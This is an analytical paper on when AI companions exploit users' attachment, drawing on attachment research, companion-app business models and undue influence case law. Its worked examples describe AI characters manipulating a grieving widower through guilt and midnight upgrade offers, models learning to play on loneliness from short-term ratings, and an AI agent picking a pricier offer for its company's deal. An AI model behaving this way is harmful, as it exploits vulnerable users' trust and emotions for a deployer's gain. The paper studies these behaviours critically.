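# Defining when an AI system exploits a user's attachment, using undue influence law and romance fraud research

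## Attachment to AI systems and the question of exploitation

An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, exist mainly for that purpose and are usually called companion apps. People also grow close to general assistants such as ChatGPT, so *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended.

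Some users become attached to an AI system, meaning that they seek closeness to it and are distressed by losing it. Psychologists first developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adults, pets and even objects. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) applies the theory's four standard markers to companion apps. An attached person stays close to the attachment figure, suffers when it is gone, turns to it for comfort, and draws from it the security to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas finds all four among users, though he concedes that the evidence for the last is thin. The evidence on loss is better, because Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology he and his co-authors asked about. They expected to mourn only a pet more.

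A user's attachment to an AI system gives power to whoever controls the system. Exploitative relational influence is the term used here for abusing that power: gaining influence through a user's attachment and using it to benefit someone else, to the user's disadvantage. This definition is only a start, because it does not settle what counts as a disadvantage or how to tell whether the influence came from the attachment.

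### Who forms these attachments

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, uses the widest definition. Based on a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026, it classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", including anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the previous six months. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults a narrower question in February, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion.

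The Elon survey suggests that many people who use AI companions are not attached to them. Of its companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about one in fifteen adult internet users.

Most of this happens on general assistants. In the Elon sample, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. But companion apps seem to produce deeper bonds. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. About half of the Replika users in one of his earlier studies had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*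 (2025).

Older people are the least likely to use AI for emotional support or companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the figures were 7% and 1%.

### What invites attachment

Four features come up repeatedly: constant availability, mirroring, expressed affection and memory. A companion app answers at any hour, which few friends will do. It also tends to reflect the user's views and feelings back with approval. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, traces part of this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to repeat a user's preferred answer. It also points to lines such as "I missed you", which present the system as having feelings. Memory lets a conversation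 continue across months, so the user doesn't have to explain again who the people in their life are.

The best evidence that such behaviour causes attachment, rather than just accompanying it, comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. Adding this direction made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

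On a 100-point scale, the warm versions raised sadness at parting by about 6 points and the sense of being understood by about 10 points. Attachment peaked with moderately warm models. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

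### Benefits and harms

AI companions relieve loneliness in the short run. In experiments by De Freitas and his co-authors, talking to one helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard explained most of the effect. Over a week of use, the relief returned each day but did not build up. When other researchers surveyed 1,006 student users of Replika, 30 wrote, unprompted, that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. A survey of current users cannot show how many others the app failed, but those thirty answers are hard to dismiss. According to Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law*, New York State's Office for the Aging gives AI companions to older adults free of charge, and recipients report good experiences.

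Two studies found no clear lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible gain in psychosocial health after four weeks. In a trial that De Freitas cites, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Overall, the companion neither improved nor worsened loneliness or human relationships.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), points towards harm. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy social use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The associations are small, though, and the study measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the app may have crowded out friends, or people whose social lives were shrinking may have turned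 to the app. Gallup likewise found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its survey could not show which came first.

The worst cases are also hard to see in averages. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), written for the campaign group Public Citizen, refers to eleven suicides attributed to companion products, some of which are now the subject of lawsuits. It also describes the grief of Replika users after the company switched off erotic role-play in 2023.

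This evidence does not show whether AI companionship is in itself harmful or beneficial. Even if it did, that would not settle the question of exploitation, because a person can benefit overall from a relationship in which they are exploited.

### How deployers earn from attachment

The deployer is the company that offers the system to users and sets its persona, incentives and prices. Most companion apps charge a subscription and sell extras on top. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports that Replika and Kindroid sell better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, while Character.AI sells memory, faster replies, newer models and ad-free use. Several of these extras are worth much more to someone who is already attached; a new user, for example, has little reason to pay for better memory.

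Some deployers use the companion character to sell. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) documents that in Replika, the companion's avatar appears behind the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. The same evaluation found that three apps assign levels to the relationship, as in a video game, and that one of them, Paradot, awards "relationship points". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) identifies limits on dialogue as another way platforms can make money from a relationship.

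Companies also benefit when users talk longer, because those users supply more data and are more likely to subscribe. Companies can train the model on intimate conversations, which makes it better at drawing out further disclosures. They can also use these conversations to sell advertising, and Claypool notes that OpenAI, Snap and Meta have all announced plans to use chat data this way. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google had put advertising into their AI products by early 2026 and that Anthropic had not.

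Companion apps are still a small business. Claypool cites a projection of about $120 million in revenue for 2025, spread over at least 337 products. But companies can also make money from users' attachment to general assistants. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying users.

### From influence to exploitation

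In an invented case, a man of 71 lost his wife five months ago. He lives alone, with some savings and a daughter in another city, and every night he talks to a character on a companion app. The app clearly labels the character as artificial, and he has never thought otherwise. He began with the free version but now pays each month so that the character will remember what he has told it about his wife.

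He is an unusual user, as the figures for his age group show. Researchers also worry about users like him. Manzini and colleagues single out the recently bereaved, and De Freitas names older people who have lost someone to care for. His evenings can illustrate five terms that people often confuse.

- Influence is any effect on what a person believes, wants or does. The character mentions a radio play, and the widower listens to it.
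- Persuasion, at its most respectable, works through true and fair reasons. The character explains why a missed blood-pressure check matters, and he books one.
- Manipulation gets round a person's judgement, often covertly, by playing on a bias or a strong emotion. The character writes that it will be frightened without him, and he stays up another hour.
- Dependence is a state the person is in, where parting has become very hard. He puts off a visit to his daughter because her house has no internet connection.
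- Exploitation takes advantage of such a state for gain. The app offers an expensive upgrade at midnight, when he is grieving most, and he buys it for fear that the character will forget his wife.

Manipulation and exploitation can occur separately. A character that used guilt to get an attached user to a doctor would be manipulating him, but for his own good. A deployer could exploit the same user without tricking him, by truthfully telling him that it will delete the character on Friday unless he pays triple.

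Attachment alone must not count as exploitation. If it did, New York's free devices would be exploitative. People also become attached to pets without being exploited. De Freitas thinks the aim should be to prevent engineered dependence, not attachment itself, since attachment can do people good. Profit cannot be enough either. Therapists charge people who rely on them, and the widower may well value his subscription more than anything else he pays for.

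Much therefore depends on the word "cost", which has to cover more than money. Knox and colleagues offer a helpful way to measure harm by comparing how the user fares with how he would have fared without the companion, and with how he would have fared with a more responsibly designed one. The widower may be better off than he would be spending his evenings in silence, but he is worse off than he would be using the same app without the midnight offer. The second comparison can identify exploitation even in a relationship that helps him on balance, though it requires someone to specify what responsible design would have been.

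### Three arrangements

A user's attachment can be used against them in three different ways, and a definition that covers only one will be of little use.

In romance fraud, a human criminal pretends to love someone to get their money, and AI can write the messages. Suppose a widower met "Elena" on a dating site, and a language model wrote all her messages to him. He is wrong about who she is and what she wants. The fraudster intends the deception and uses the model as a tool.

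A company that profits from an openly artificial product tells no such lie. The widower knows that he is talking to software and roughly what he pays for it. Huntington suggests that he may still misjudge the relationship. In an interview for Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she says that users feel they are with a chatbot but are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". Any wrong lies in how the company uses the bond, through its prices, its timing and what its characters say, including emotional appeals when a user tries to say goodbye.

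The hardest case is a model that learned exploitative conduct in training without anyone choosing it. Developers commonly train models to give the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Kirk and colleagues observe that these ratings usually come from brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people use the models for months. A model could therefore learn to play on the need for company because doing so wins approval in the first ten minutes. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how such ratings mislead. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, but sadness at parting had grown.

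Manzini and colleagues describe manipulation as intentional, but they also warn that users may be exposed to it without the assistant or its developers intending it. Both statements are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile. Requiring intent would exclude conduct that nobody chose, but a definition without that requirement may cover every product that people happen to love. Unintended manipulation is also not always easy to separate from deliberate profit. A company that trains a model to maximise time spent has chosen that target, even if it didn't choose what the model says, and a company that learns of the conduct and leaves it in place has made another kind of choice.

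Huntington argues that rules for AI companions should draw on family law, because it already deals with attachment and the vulnerability that comes with it. Undue influence law is a closer fit for the narrower question of exploitation, because courts have long separated gifts made out of affection from gifts that someone used affection to extract, without treating affection itself as a wrong. Romance fraud researchers address the same problem by studying how people build affection in order to use it.

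## The legal test for undue influence

Undue influence is a ground on which courts undo a gift, contract or will because someone obtained the consent behind it improperly. Most of the doctrine comes from the Court of Chancery. Common law judges would undo a transaction made under duress, which at first meant little more than physical violence. Chancery judges also undid transactions obtained through subtler persuasion, including persuasion that relied on trust and affection.

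### How the intention was produced

In Huguenin v Baseley (1807), a widow had settled property on a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, did not think it was enough that she had known what she was doing. He asked "how the intention was produced", and judges have repeated the phrase ever since. The history of a decision matters because an influenced person often understands the decision itself. The widower who buys a companion app's midnight upgrade knows what it costs and that he is paying a software company, but Eldon would still have asked what made him want it.

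The Court of Appeal faced the same question in Allcard v Skinner (1887), where nobody had set out to cheat anyone. Allen (2022) recounts in *Allcard v Skinner* that Miss Allcard's priest introduced her in 1868 to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the London poor. She later took a vow of poverty, accepted a rule of obedience, and could not seek outside advice without the consent of the Lady Superior, Miss Skinner. Over several years she gave Miss Skinner £10,171 in money and railway stock (about £1.3 million in 2020 prices), most of which went to charity. She left in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and sued in 1885 to get her property back.

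The trial judge, Kekewich, found for the sisterhood. He thought she had acted with "intelligent intention" and gave weight to advice from her brother, a barrister. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence had shown an unusually intelligent woman who knew exactly what she had done.

The Court of Appeal disagreed on the law but agreed that the sisterhood had acted honestly. Lord Justice Lindley found no deception and no pressure beyond that of the vows and rules, and he accepted that neither Miss Skinner nor the priest had kept any of the money for themselves. The judges still presumed undue influence, because one of the rules equated the voice of the Superior with the voice of God, and a woman living under such rules could not freely exercise her own will. Miss Allcard had also said several times that she wanted to leave, and Miss Skinner had told her she was bound for life.

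Kekewich had concentrated on how free she was when she chose the life, but Lord Justice Bowen thought he should have asked how free she was when she made the gifts. Allen agrees with Bowen, because influence changes as a relationship goes on. Kekewich's mistake would be easy to repeat with a companion app. A user's choice of a product from a list on his first evening is poor evidence of how freely he buys an upgrade a year later.

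Lindley also supplied the rule that later courts quote most. A small gift to a trusted person stands unless there is proof that the recipient used their influence to get it. But if the gift is too large to explain by "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives", the recipient has to justify it. The size of the gift matters as evidence because ordinary generosity explains a birthday present much more easily than it explains giving away everything one owns.

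Miss Allcard lost anyway, because Lindley and Bowen held that she had waited too long by bringing her claim six years after leaving the sisterhood. Lord Justice Cotton dissented, but even he would have returned only what Miss Skinner still held, partly because Miss Allcard had approved of the charitable spending. Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, doubts that reason because Miss Allcard was still under the sisterhood's influence when she approved. The ruling on delay would also be difficult to apply to attached users who never leave the AI system, since Miss Allcard's time for complaint ran from the day she left the sisterhood.

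### The two facts that raise the presumption

The leading modern authority in England is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals about wives who had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls gave the main opinion and began with the basic principles of undue influence.

He described two forms of unacceptable persuasion. One is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and the other is taking unfair advantage of influence acquired through a relationship. This abuse may involve no visible act of persuasion, because the influenced person may already be willing to agree to whatever the other proposes. His example was a Victorian father, short of money, who got his inexperienced children to pledge their expected inheritance for his mortgage debts. Nobody could prove that the father had pressed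 them, but the judge inferred it because the children were still under his control and knew little of business, and the father never came to court to explain himself.

Most claims about relationships succeed in the same way, by inference. The claimant has to prove two facts:

- The claimant placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over the claimant.
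- The transaction calls for explanation, because the relationship does not readily account for it.

Once both are proved, the other side must produce evidence that it did not abuse its influence. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence, but Lord Nicholls meant something weaker than the word suggests. He compared it to the inference judges draw in accident cases. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window on to a passer-by, a court may infer carelessness unless the owner has a better explanation, but the passer-by still has to prove the case. In the same way, the two facts are good evidence that someone abused a relationship. A claimant who has other evidence can win without the presumption.

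Counsel in one of the appeals asked the judges to drop the requirement that the transaction call for explanation. Lord Nicholls refused, because without it the law would presume undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present or a client agreed to pay a solicitor a reasonable fee. He added that the worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be.

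Earlier judges had called this requirement "manifest disadvantage", and he thought the label had caused trouble. A wife who guarantees her husband's overdraft gets nothing in return, which looks like a disadvantage, but she may live off the business that the overdraft supports. Strictly, a claimant does not have to show any disadvantage, though people seldom sue over transactions that did them no harm. Undue influence is broader in this respect than exploitative relational influence, which requires a disadvantage to the user.

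In a few relationships, the claimant does not need to prove trust. Judges presume irrebuttably that parents have influence over their children, guardians over wards, trustees over beneficiaries, solicitors over clients, doctors over patients, and religious advisers over the people they advise. The defendant can still dispute that the influence was abused. A solicitor, for example, cannot deny having had influence over a client, but can show that the client made the gift freely.

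Husbands and wives are not on the list of relationships in which courts presume influence. The Chancery judges knew that husbands had plenty of opportunity to misuse a wife's confidence, but they saw nothing strange in a wife making large gifts to her husband out of affection. Australian judges once presumed that a man had influence over his fiancée, but the High Court of Australia rejected that presumption in Thorne v Kennedy (2017). Love can therefore be the source of influence, but it is also an ordinary motive for large gifts. It is less clear that love for a character explains large payments to the company that runs it.

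Lord Nicholls declined to define undue influence any further. Judges have spoken of trust, reliance, dependence and vulnerability on one side and of ascendancy, domination and control on the other, but he thought that none of these words covered every case. Allen complains that the authorities give courts little practical help in deciding when religious influence becomes undue. Anyone testing an AI system would face the same problem, though American law offers more guidance.

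### The American lists

In disputes over wills, English courts require proof of undue influence, but American courts sometimes presume it. The presumption usually arises when a beneficiary had a confidential relationship with the will-maker and suspicious circumstances surrounded the making of the will. A relationship is confidential when one person trusts or depends on another enough to give the other power over their decisions. Suspicious circumstances include haste, secrecy, the will-maker's weakened health, an unexplained break with earlier wills, and the beneficiary's help in preparing the document.

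Some states, including Wisconsin, also use a list of four elements: the will-maker was susceptible, the accused had the opportunity to influence them, the accused was disposed to do so improperly, and the result was what the accused wanted. Disposition is difficult to apply to AI. A fraudster plainly has it, but a company may have only an incentive, and it is hard to define a model's disposition apart from what the model tends to do.

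The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) covers tactics in much more detail than either of these tests. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. By the time he got home, he had been awake for forty hours. His principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment, assured him they had his interests at heart, and urged him to resign immediately. If he refused, they said, the district would fire him and publicise the arrest. They told him there was no time to see a lawyer. He resigned, and when the charges were dismissed a month later, he asked for his job back.

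The court had to decide only whether this story, if true, amounted to undue influence, and it held that it did. It relied on the excessive pressure put on someone vulnerable to it, or "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The vulnerability can be brief, and exhaustion or grief is enough. A person of normal strength can also be unduly influenced in principle if the pressure is extraordinary, though the court knew of few such cases. The court found no duress, because the officials had threatened only lawful proceedings, and no confidential relationship, because an employer and an employee negotiating a resignation are each expected to look after themselves.

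The court then listed seven signs that tend to accompany over-persuasion:

- discussion of the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completion of it in an unusual place
- insistence on finishing at once
- extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- the absence of advisers on the weaker side
- claims that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser

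No single sign is decisive, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive. The court gave examples from older cases. In one, four relatives of a murdered man visited his pregnant widow a day or two after the funeral and persuaded her to sign away her share of his estate. The business could have waited for weeks, and the judges saw no reason for the haste except her grief. In another, a broker arrived with four other people at one in the morning and told a landowner that the deal would fall through unless she signed before daylight.

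An upgrade offered to a grieving man at midnight, for one night only, resembles both cases. But several of the signs are weaker evidence of undue influence when the persuader is an app. The widower may usually talk to his character at midnight, and he is almost always alone, with no adviser, whether the character is selling him something or discussing a radio play. A test that counted these signs without adjustment would flag many innocent conversations. Pressure to finish at once and warnings about delay are more useful here, because they depend on what the character says or the sales screen displays.

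The court was also anxious not to release people from agreements they merely regretted. A woman who buys a dress on impulse after a saleswoman has used "all her wiles" has to keep it, and so does a man who buys desert land because the seller has talked him into expecting another Palm Springs.

California's legislature later defined undue influence for cases of elder abuse, and the definition has been in force since 2014. Under section 15610.70 (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, 2025), undue influence is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". A court must consider four factors.

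The test for undue influence has four factors. The first is how vulnerable the victim was, for example because they were ill, distressed, isolated or dependent on others, and whether the influencer was aware of this or ought to have been. The second is the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer or expert. The third is the influencer's tactics, which include controlling whom the victim sees, using haste or secrecy, and the "use of affection, intimidation, or coercion". The fourth is the fairness of the result, including the value of what the victim received and any departure from the victim's earlier intentions. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

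The mention of affection matters for AI companions because it treats warmth, like threats, as a possible means of overcoming someone's will. The test still requires excessive persuasion and an unfair result, so warmth is not suspect in itself.

Nerenberg (2019), in *Undue Influence in Policy and Practice*, sorts the elements of undue influence found in law and psychology into four groups: the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's source of power, the tactics, and the improper outcome. The table uses the same groups to compare the tests.

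| Test | Source of power | Vulnerability | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English law, overt pressure | None needed beforehand | Not required | Improper pressure or coercion | Need not be disadvantageous |
| English law, presumption from a relationship | Trust or ascendancy, automatic in some relationships | Not required, but can help to prove ascendancy | No overt act needed | A transaction that calls for explanation |
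| American will contests, presumption | Confidential relationship | Weakened health can be a suspicious circumstance | Haste, secrecy or help in preparing the will can be suspicious circumstances | An unnatural gift can be a suspicious circumstance |
| Susceptibility, opportunity, disposition, result | Opportunity | Susceptibility | Disposition to influence improperly | The outcome the influencer wanted |
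| California, over-persuasion | None needed | Usually needed, but may be brief | Excessive pressure, often shown by several of the seven signs | An act against the person's own judgement |
| California, elder abuse statute | Apparent authority | Vulnerability, and whether the influencer should have known of it | Tactics, including the use of affection | Inequity, which is not enough alone |

The tests differ most in the weight they give to conduct. An English claimant who bases the claim on a relationship need not identify an improper act, whereas Odorizzi's case was almost entirely about what two officials said in his apartment. But under all of the tests, neither one person's influence over another nor a bad bargain is enough on its own to prove undue influence.

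### What the doctrine protects

These differences reflect a dispute about why courts should intervene at all. Some lawyers think the doctrine protects the quality of the weaker party's consent. Others think it responds to wrongdoing by the stronger party, or that it exists to prevent abuse of trust whether or not anyone can prove abuse. The answer determines what a test for AI would have to measure.

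The legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin are the best-known defenders of the consent view. They hold that courts undo these transactions because the claimant's will was impaired, much as courts return money paid by mistake. On their view, the recipient may be innocent. This fits Allcard, where the judges found no fault in Miss Skinner's conduct.

Ridge correctly objects that Miss Allcard knew what she was doing, but this does not refute Eldon's view that a person could understand a gift and still not make it independently. It is harder to decide how much dependence is too much. Bowen himself said in Allcard that people under the most complete influence of religious feeling are free to act on it, and "not the less free because they are enthusiasts". People in love are presumably just as free to act on their feelings.

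An AI test built on consent would focus on the user's state of mind. For the widower, the questions would be whether he could weigh the upgrade on its merits and whether he would have bought it if he had not been afraid of losing the character. Nobody's intentions would matter, so the test could apply to a model whose conduct nobody chose. But a company might also fail the test when it had done nothing to cause its user's infatuation. Applying the test would also require good evidence of the user's state of mind, which is hard to get from chat logs.

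On the wrongdoing view, which Ridge prefers, the test would depend on what the deployer knew and did, such as whether the company knew which users were grieving, or whether it tried out midnight offers and kept them because lonely people bought more. Lord Nicholls's language often fits this view, as when he describes a defendant who abused his influence and "preferred his own interests". The view is easy to apply to a fraudster and reasonably easy to apply to a company that has left a record of its choices, but harder to apply to a model whose conduct nobody chose.

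Two Australian cases that Ridge discusses show how little wrongdoing a court may require before it sets a gift aside. In Quek v Beggs (1990), a terminally ill woman gave most of her property to her Baptist pastor. On a generous reading of the facts, he sincerely shared her belief that God had asked her to do it. The court set the gifts aside. In Hartigan v International Society for Krishna Consciousness (2002), a young mother gave away a farm, her only substantial asset, because of her own understanding of scripture. The judge found that nobody had worked on her to act against her interests. He still set the gift aside, partly because the society's two representatives should have noticed that she had misunderstood its teaching, corrected her, and arranged independent advice.

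The representatives arguably did wrong by accepting a gift that should have worried them. A deployer could be at fault in the same way if it kept taking users' money after it had reason to suspect that its model was exploiting their loneliness. This extends the wrongdoing view to some conduct that nobody planned, but not to the period before anyone could have known about the exploitation.

*Allcard* remains a problem for Ridge, since the judges cleared Miss Skinner of any impropriety. Ridge answers that courts presume abuse in such relationships because the risk of abuse is high and because they want people in positions of trust to meet a high standard. This is close to the preventive view, whose classic statement is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936).

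John Buttress was a labourer of about 67 who could not read or write. His wife had managed their affairs, and after her death he turned to one relative after another for help. Within months he was relying on Mrs Johnson, a relative of his wife's who had been kind during her last illness. His cottage was almost all he had, and he lived on the rent. He transferred it to Mrs Johnson at her solicitor's office, where nobody pointed out that he was giving away nearly everything and getting nothing in return.

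Chief Justice Latham said that nobody had proved undue influence against Mrs Johnson. He still held that the transfer should be set aside, because of a general policy of "preventing the possible abuse of relations of trust and confidence". Justice Dixon also thought the evidence would be insufficient if the law required positive proof. Only Justice Starke, who doubted that there was a special relationship, based his decision on a finding of actual pressure.

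Dixon justified placing the burden on the person with influence by noting that this person knows more than anyone else about how the gift came about, and has chosen to accept a benefit that may well come from an abuse of trust. The two people are also so close that an outsider can hardly disentangle the motives. If a deployer is ever in that position, these reasons apply to it with some force, because it has the conversation logs and the sales data, and nobody can easily say which of a year's conversations led the widower to pay.

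Bigwood (2026), in *Rescuing 'Fiduciary' Undue Influence Law in Australia*, argues that this presumption differs in kind from the one Lord Nicholls described. Lord Nicholls treated the two facts as evidence that abuse occurred, whereas Bigwood treats them as establishing a risk of abuse. On Bigwood's account, the recipient must then prove a separate point, that the donor gave free and informed consent. The burden of proof does not shift, because the claimant never had to prove abuse.

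Suppose the widower pays £8,000 for lifetime access to his character. The deployer proves that it offers the same package to every user, at random hours, and has never singled out the bereaved. Lord Nicholls might accept that as a satisfactory answer, since it makes the deployer less likely to have used its influence over the widower. If the judge could not decide whether it had, the widower would lose. On Bigwood's account, the deployer's evidence is irrelevant because it doesn't show whether the widower decided freely. A judge who could not decide whether he did would have to find for him.

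Bigwood complains that courts shift between these positions. In Wu v Wu (2024), a dispute over a family home, the court first adopted the preventive view. It then said the doctrine focuses on the quality of consent, suggested that a claimant must show improper use of influence, and finally declared undue influence "established". Bigwood also doubts that the preventive view survives in Australia, because the judges in Thorne v Kennedy treated the presumption as an ordinary matter of proof. He may be right about the precedents, but that does not settle which approach would work best for AI systems.

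The preventive view has the clearest practical advantage. It puts the burden on the party with the records, and it covers all three arrangements, including the one in which nobody chose the model's conduct. It also gives deployers a reason to build in safeguards before anything goes wrong. The drawback is that some honest companies will fail to justify payments that their users made freely.

The presumption cannot, however, define exploitation. The judges in Allcard did not think that Miss Skinner had exploited anyone, but she would have had to return what was left of the gift if the claim had not been delayed. An auditor who applied the presumption could report that a deployer had failed to justify a payment. To call the payment exploitative, the auditor would also need evidence that the user's attachment led to it and that the system or its deployer used that attachment to get it.

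## Whether trust in an AI system makes a confidential relationship

A user who wanted a court to presume undue influence would first have to show a confidential relationship. The argument that trust in an AI system can create one has three steps.

1. The law asks whether one party in fact trusted the other, not what type of relationship they had.
2. Some users trust AI systems in the way the law requires.
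3. That trust gives the system, and so the company that controls it, power over their decisions.

The last step has the least evidence behind it.

### Trust, whatever the relationship

In Etridge, a House of Lords case, Lord Nicholls said that nobody could list every relationship in which one person might abuse influence over another. He agreed with Sir Guenter Treitel, who wrote a leading textbook on contract, that the question is whether one party placed enough trust in the other. Bank customers do not normally trust their bank that much, but in exceptional cases one may. The same is plausibly true of AI users. Asking ChatGPT for recipes does not create a confidential relationship, but an unusual user might trust it enough to form one.

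The trust does not have to concern money. In *Thompson v Foy* (2009), Mr Justice Lewison refused to limit the test to people who rely on someone to manage their finances, because he thought that limit was inconsistent with *Allcard v Skinner*. The broader test helps users of companion apps, who seldom ask a character to manage their money.

Courts do not presume undue influence between spouses, but in *Yerkey v Jones* (1939), Justice Dixon said that a court will weigh a husband's opportunities for abuse along with the other evidence. A user in love with an AI character would likewise need evidence of trust, as a wife does.

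A possible reason to treat companion apps more strictly than husbands is that hardly anyone gives gifts to a software company out of love. A court or legislature could therefore presume a confidential relationship with every user, but the Elon University survey suggests that many users are not attached to the system at all.

### Influence through a machine

All of these cases concern influence between people. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts have generally applied the doctrine only to humans. They add that AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans define, but they still see a risk of undue influence "via AI" on users' choices.

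If a confidential relationship requires two minds, a chatbot cannot be party to one. But if people gave the chatbot its purposes, the user may have the relevant relationship with those people, who exert their influence through it. Trust in a persona gives power to whoever controls it. In the invented romance fraud, the fraudster behind "Elena" had influence over the widower even though a language model wrote her messages.

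A deployer has the same kind of control, but its users know that a company runs the character. A user can trust the character and distrust the company that charges him, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest. The widower's distrust might protect him from an upgrade offered in a company email, but it would protect him less if the character made the offer.

The purpose of the doctrine does not obviously depend on a sentient influencer either. In Hammond v Osborn (2002), Sir Martin Nourse quoted Lord Justice Cotton in Allcard for the view that the doctrine exists to prevent the abuse of influence. On that view, the user's trust and someone's ability to profit from it matter more than whether the machine is sentient. Whether anyone must have intended the exploitation is a separate question about responsibility.

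Huntington calls the bond between a user and an AI companion a relationship because users experience it as one, and some say they feel closer to their companion than to their best human friend. She accepts that the companion feels nothing and that the user has only the illusion of being loved. She uses family law to explain why the state should be involved. Lawmakers already support good relationships and intervene in abusive and neglectful ones. They often have to correct an imbalance of power, and she finds a similar imbalance between users and technology companies. She thinks ordinary consumer protection and negligence claims may help but do not address the user's attachment.

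This is a good argument for regulating companion apps, but it doesn't establish a confidential relationship. Even marriage doesn't create one by itself. A user has to show trust or dependence as well as a bond.

English judges may have to decide these questions without much help from legislation. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026) notes that the European Union's ban on manipulative AI will not apply in the UK, and that people will sign contracts under such manipulation whether or not the law prohibits it. Courts will then have to decide whether those contracts are valid.

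### Information fiduciaries and AI fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or solicitor, must put another person's interests before their own. Some American scholars want technology companies to owe their users a similar duty. It would go further than undue influence law, which mainly undoes transactions afterwards, by requiring loyalty throughout the relationship.

More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Scholars debated the idea at length, but it never took hold in law. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) argues that it failed because platforms lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Someone scrolling through a social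 media feed, for example, has not asked the platform to look after anything. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and Marks argues that these systems cultivate all three features.

Marks would decide each case by looking at how the company designed and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. Self-presentation is a new factor because no earlier tool could tell users that it had their interests at heart. Marks thinks that when a chatbot says such things, it can create a fiduciary duty, which falls on the deployer. The deployer would have to avoid self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance, and it could not use its terms of service to escape these duties.

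*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of disloyalty. A user asks an AI agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) had already asked what people should assume in such cases, given that they generally expect a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser to act in their interests.

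Marks's argument fits this shopper better than it fits the widower. The shopper delegated a task with a clear purpose, but the widower has only talked with the character. He is plainly vulnerable, but a court would struggle to say what the character had undertaken to do for him, unless the company had advertised that the character would take care of him, or the character had promised to.

Marks also seems to offer less protection to people who trust a system without encouragement. He describes a spectrum from systems marketed in the traditional roles of fiduciaries to systems that users credit with an authority nobody claimed for them, and the duties depend on where a system falls. Undue influence law can be more generous to people who are mistaken. In the Krishna Consciousness case, the court returned a farm to a woman who had misread scripture by herself. Marks's approach is the better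 starting point for defining exploitation, because a company that neither invites a user's trust nor knows about it is not exploiting him. It may be exploiting him if it learns of his trust and then charges him more.

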